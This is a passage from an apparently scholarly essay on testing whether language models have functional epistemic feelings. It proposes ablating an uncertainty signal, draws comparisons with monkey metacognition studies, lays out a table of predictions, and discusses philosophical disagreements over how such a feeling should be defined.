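Suppose the AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.55 for abstention and from 0.74 to 0.56 for stated confidence, so each loses 75% of its margin above chance. If decisions about history questions lose a similar share, accuracy stays at 64%, and the same intervention on a random direction removes only 5% of the margin, then a single signal probably served all three purposes. If only stated confidence gets worse, the direction is specific to reporting confidence. If accuracy also falls, the intervention probably damaged the model's knowledge as well as its assessment of that knowledge.

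Models may hold copies of a signal in more than one place, as Gemma apparently did at the last token of its answer and at the line break after it. This would make a negative result hard to interpret, so researchers would need to remove the signal at every token and layer where they could find it.

With the real pulse but not the sham one, Cai and colleagues' monkeys waited less after slower responses (a correlation of −0.195), as if they had begun to use their own slowness as a cue. Researchers could look for a similar shift in a model that has lost its signal, where it still abstains, but on questions that look hard instead of those it would get wrong.

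The monkeys' confidence was also highly specific to either memory or perception, so expecting one signal in a model to serve every task would be too strict. The second subject should therefore require a similar kind of recall to the first.

Researchers have run parts of this test by steering reasoning models along confidence directions and by removing uncertainty directions from Llama. But no published experiment seems to have disabled one signal and then measured control, transfer, report and accuracy together.

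### The predictions side by side

| Test | If the model has a functional epistemic feeling | If it has only output statistics or learned habits | Run on models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to a new subject | It declines the questions it would get wrong | It declines questions that look hard, or stops declining | Partly, with mixed results |
| Deciding before answering | The decision still follows its own uncertainty | The link disappears | Yes; the link weakened but generally remained |
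| Teaching half of a set of invented facts | It declines more of the facts it never saw | It declines both halves equally | Only a rough version, which a model failed |
| Making a question familiar | Confidence and attempts may rise while accuracy stays the same | Confidence changes only with the spread of answers | Partly; the judgment shifted, but there are no data on attempts |
| Training without talk of confidence | Use of a neutral symbol spreads to new subjects | The model must learn each subject separately | Apparently not |
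| Disabling one signal | Control, transfer and report fail together while accuracy holds | They fail separately, or accuracy falls too | Only in parts |

### Disagreements about the definition

Even if a model passed every test in the table, Carruthers could accept the results and call its state an appraisal of risk, and Proust could accept them and call the state metacognitive but not a feeling. The tests also wouldn't settle whether the model knows it is uncertain, which Perner distinguishes from being uncertain, because a model that acts on its uncertainty may or may not represent itself as uncertain. Someone who holds that a feeling must be conscious wouldn't be persuaded that the model has one, because the tests measure only what a state does.

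Which cues may count is also partly a matter of definition. Hampton separates private signals, such as a memory, from public ones that an observer could use equally well, such as hesitation. Subias and colleagues reply that people may use external cues to judge their own knowledge, so ruling out every animal that does so could be a mistake. Hampton compares the problem to early experiments in which an animal saw a light above one of several doors and had to wait before approaching that door. Some animals succeeded by facing the right door throughout the wait. Whether they remembered it depends on what "remembering" means. The same question arises when a model judges its uncertainty by rereading its own "Wait".
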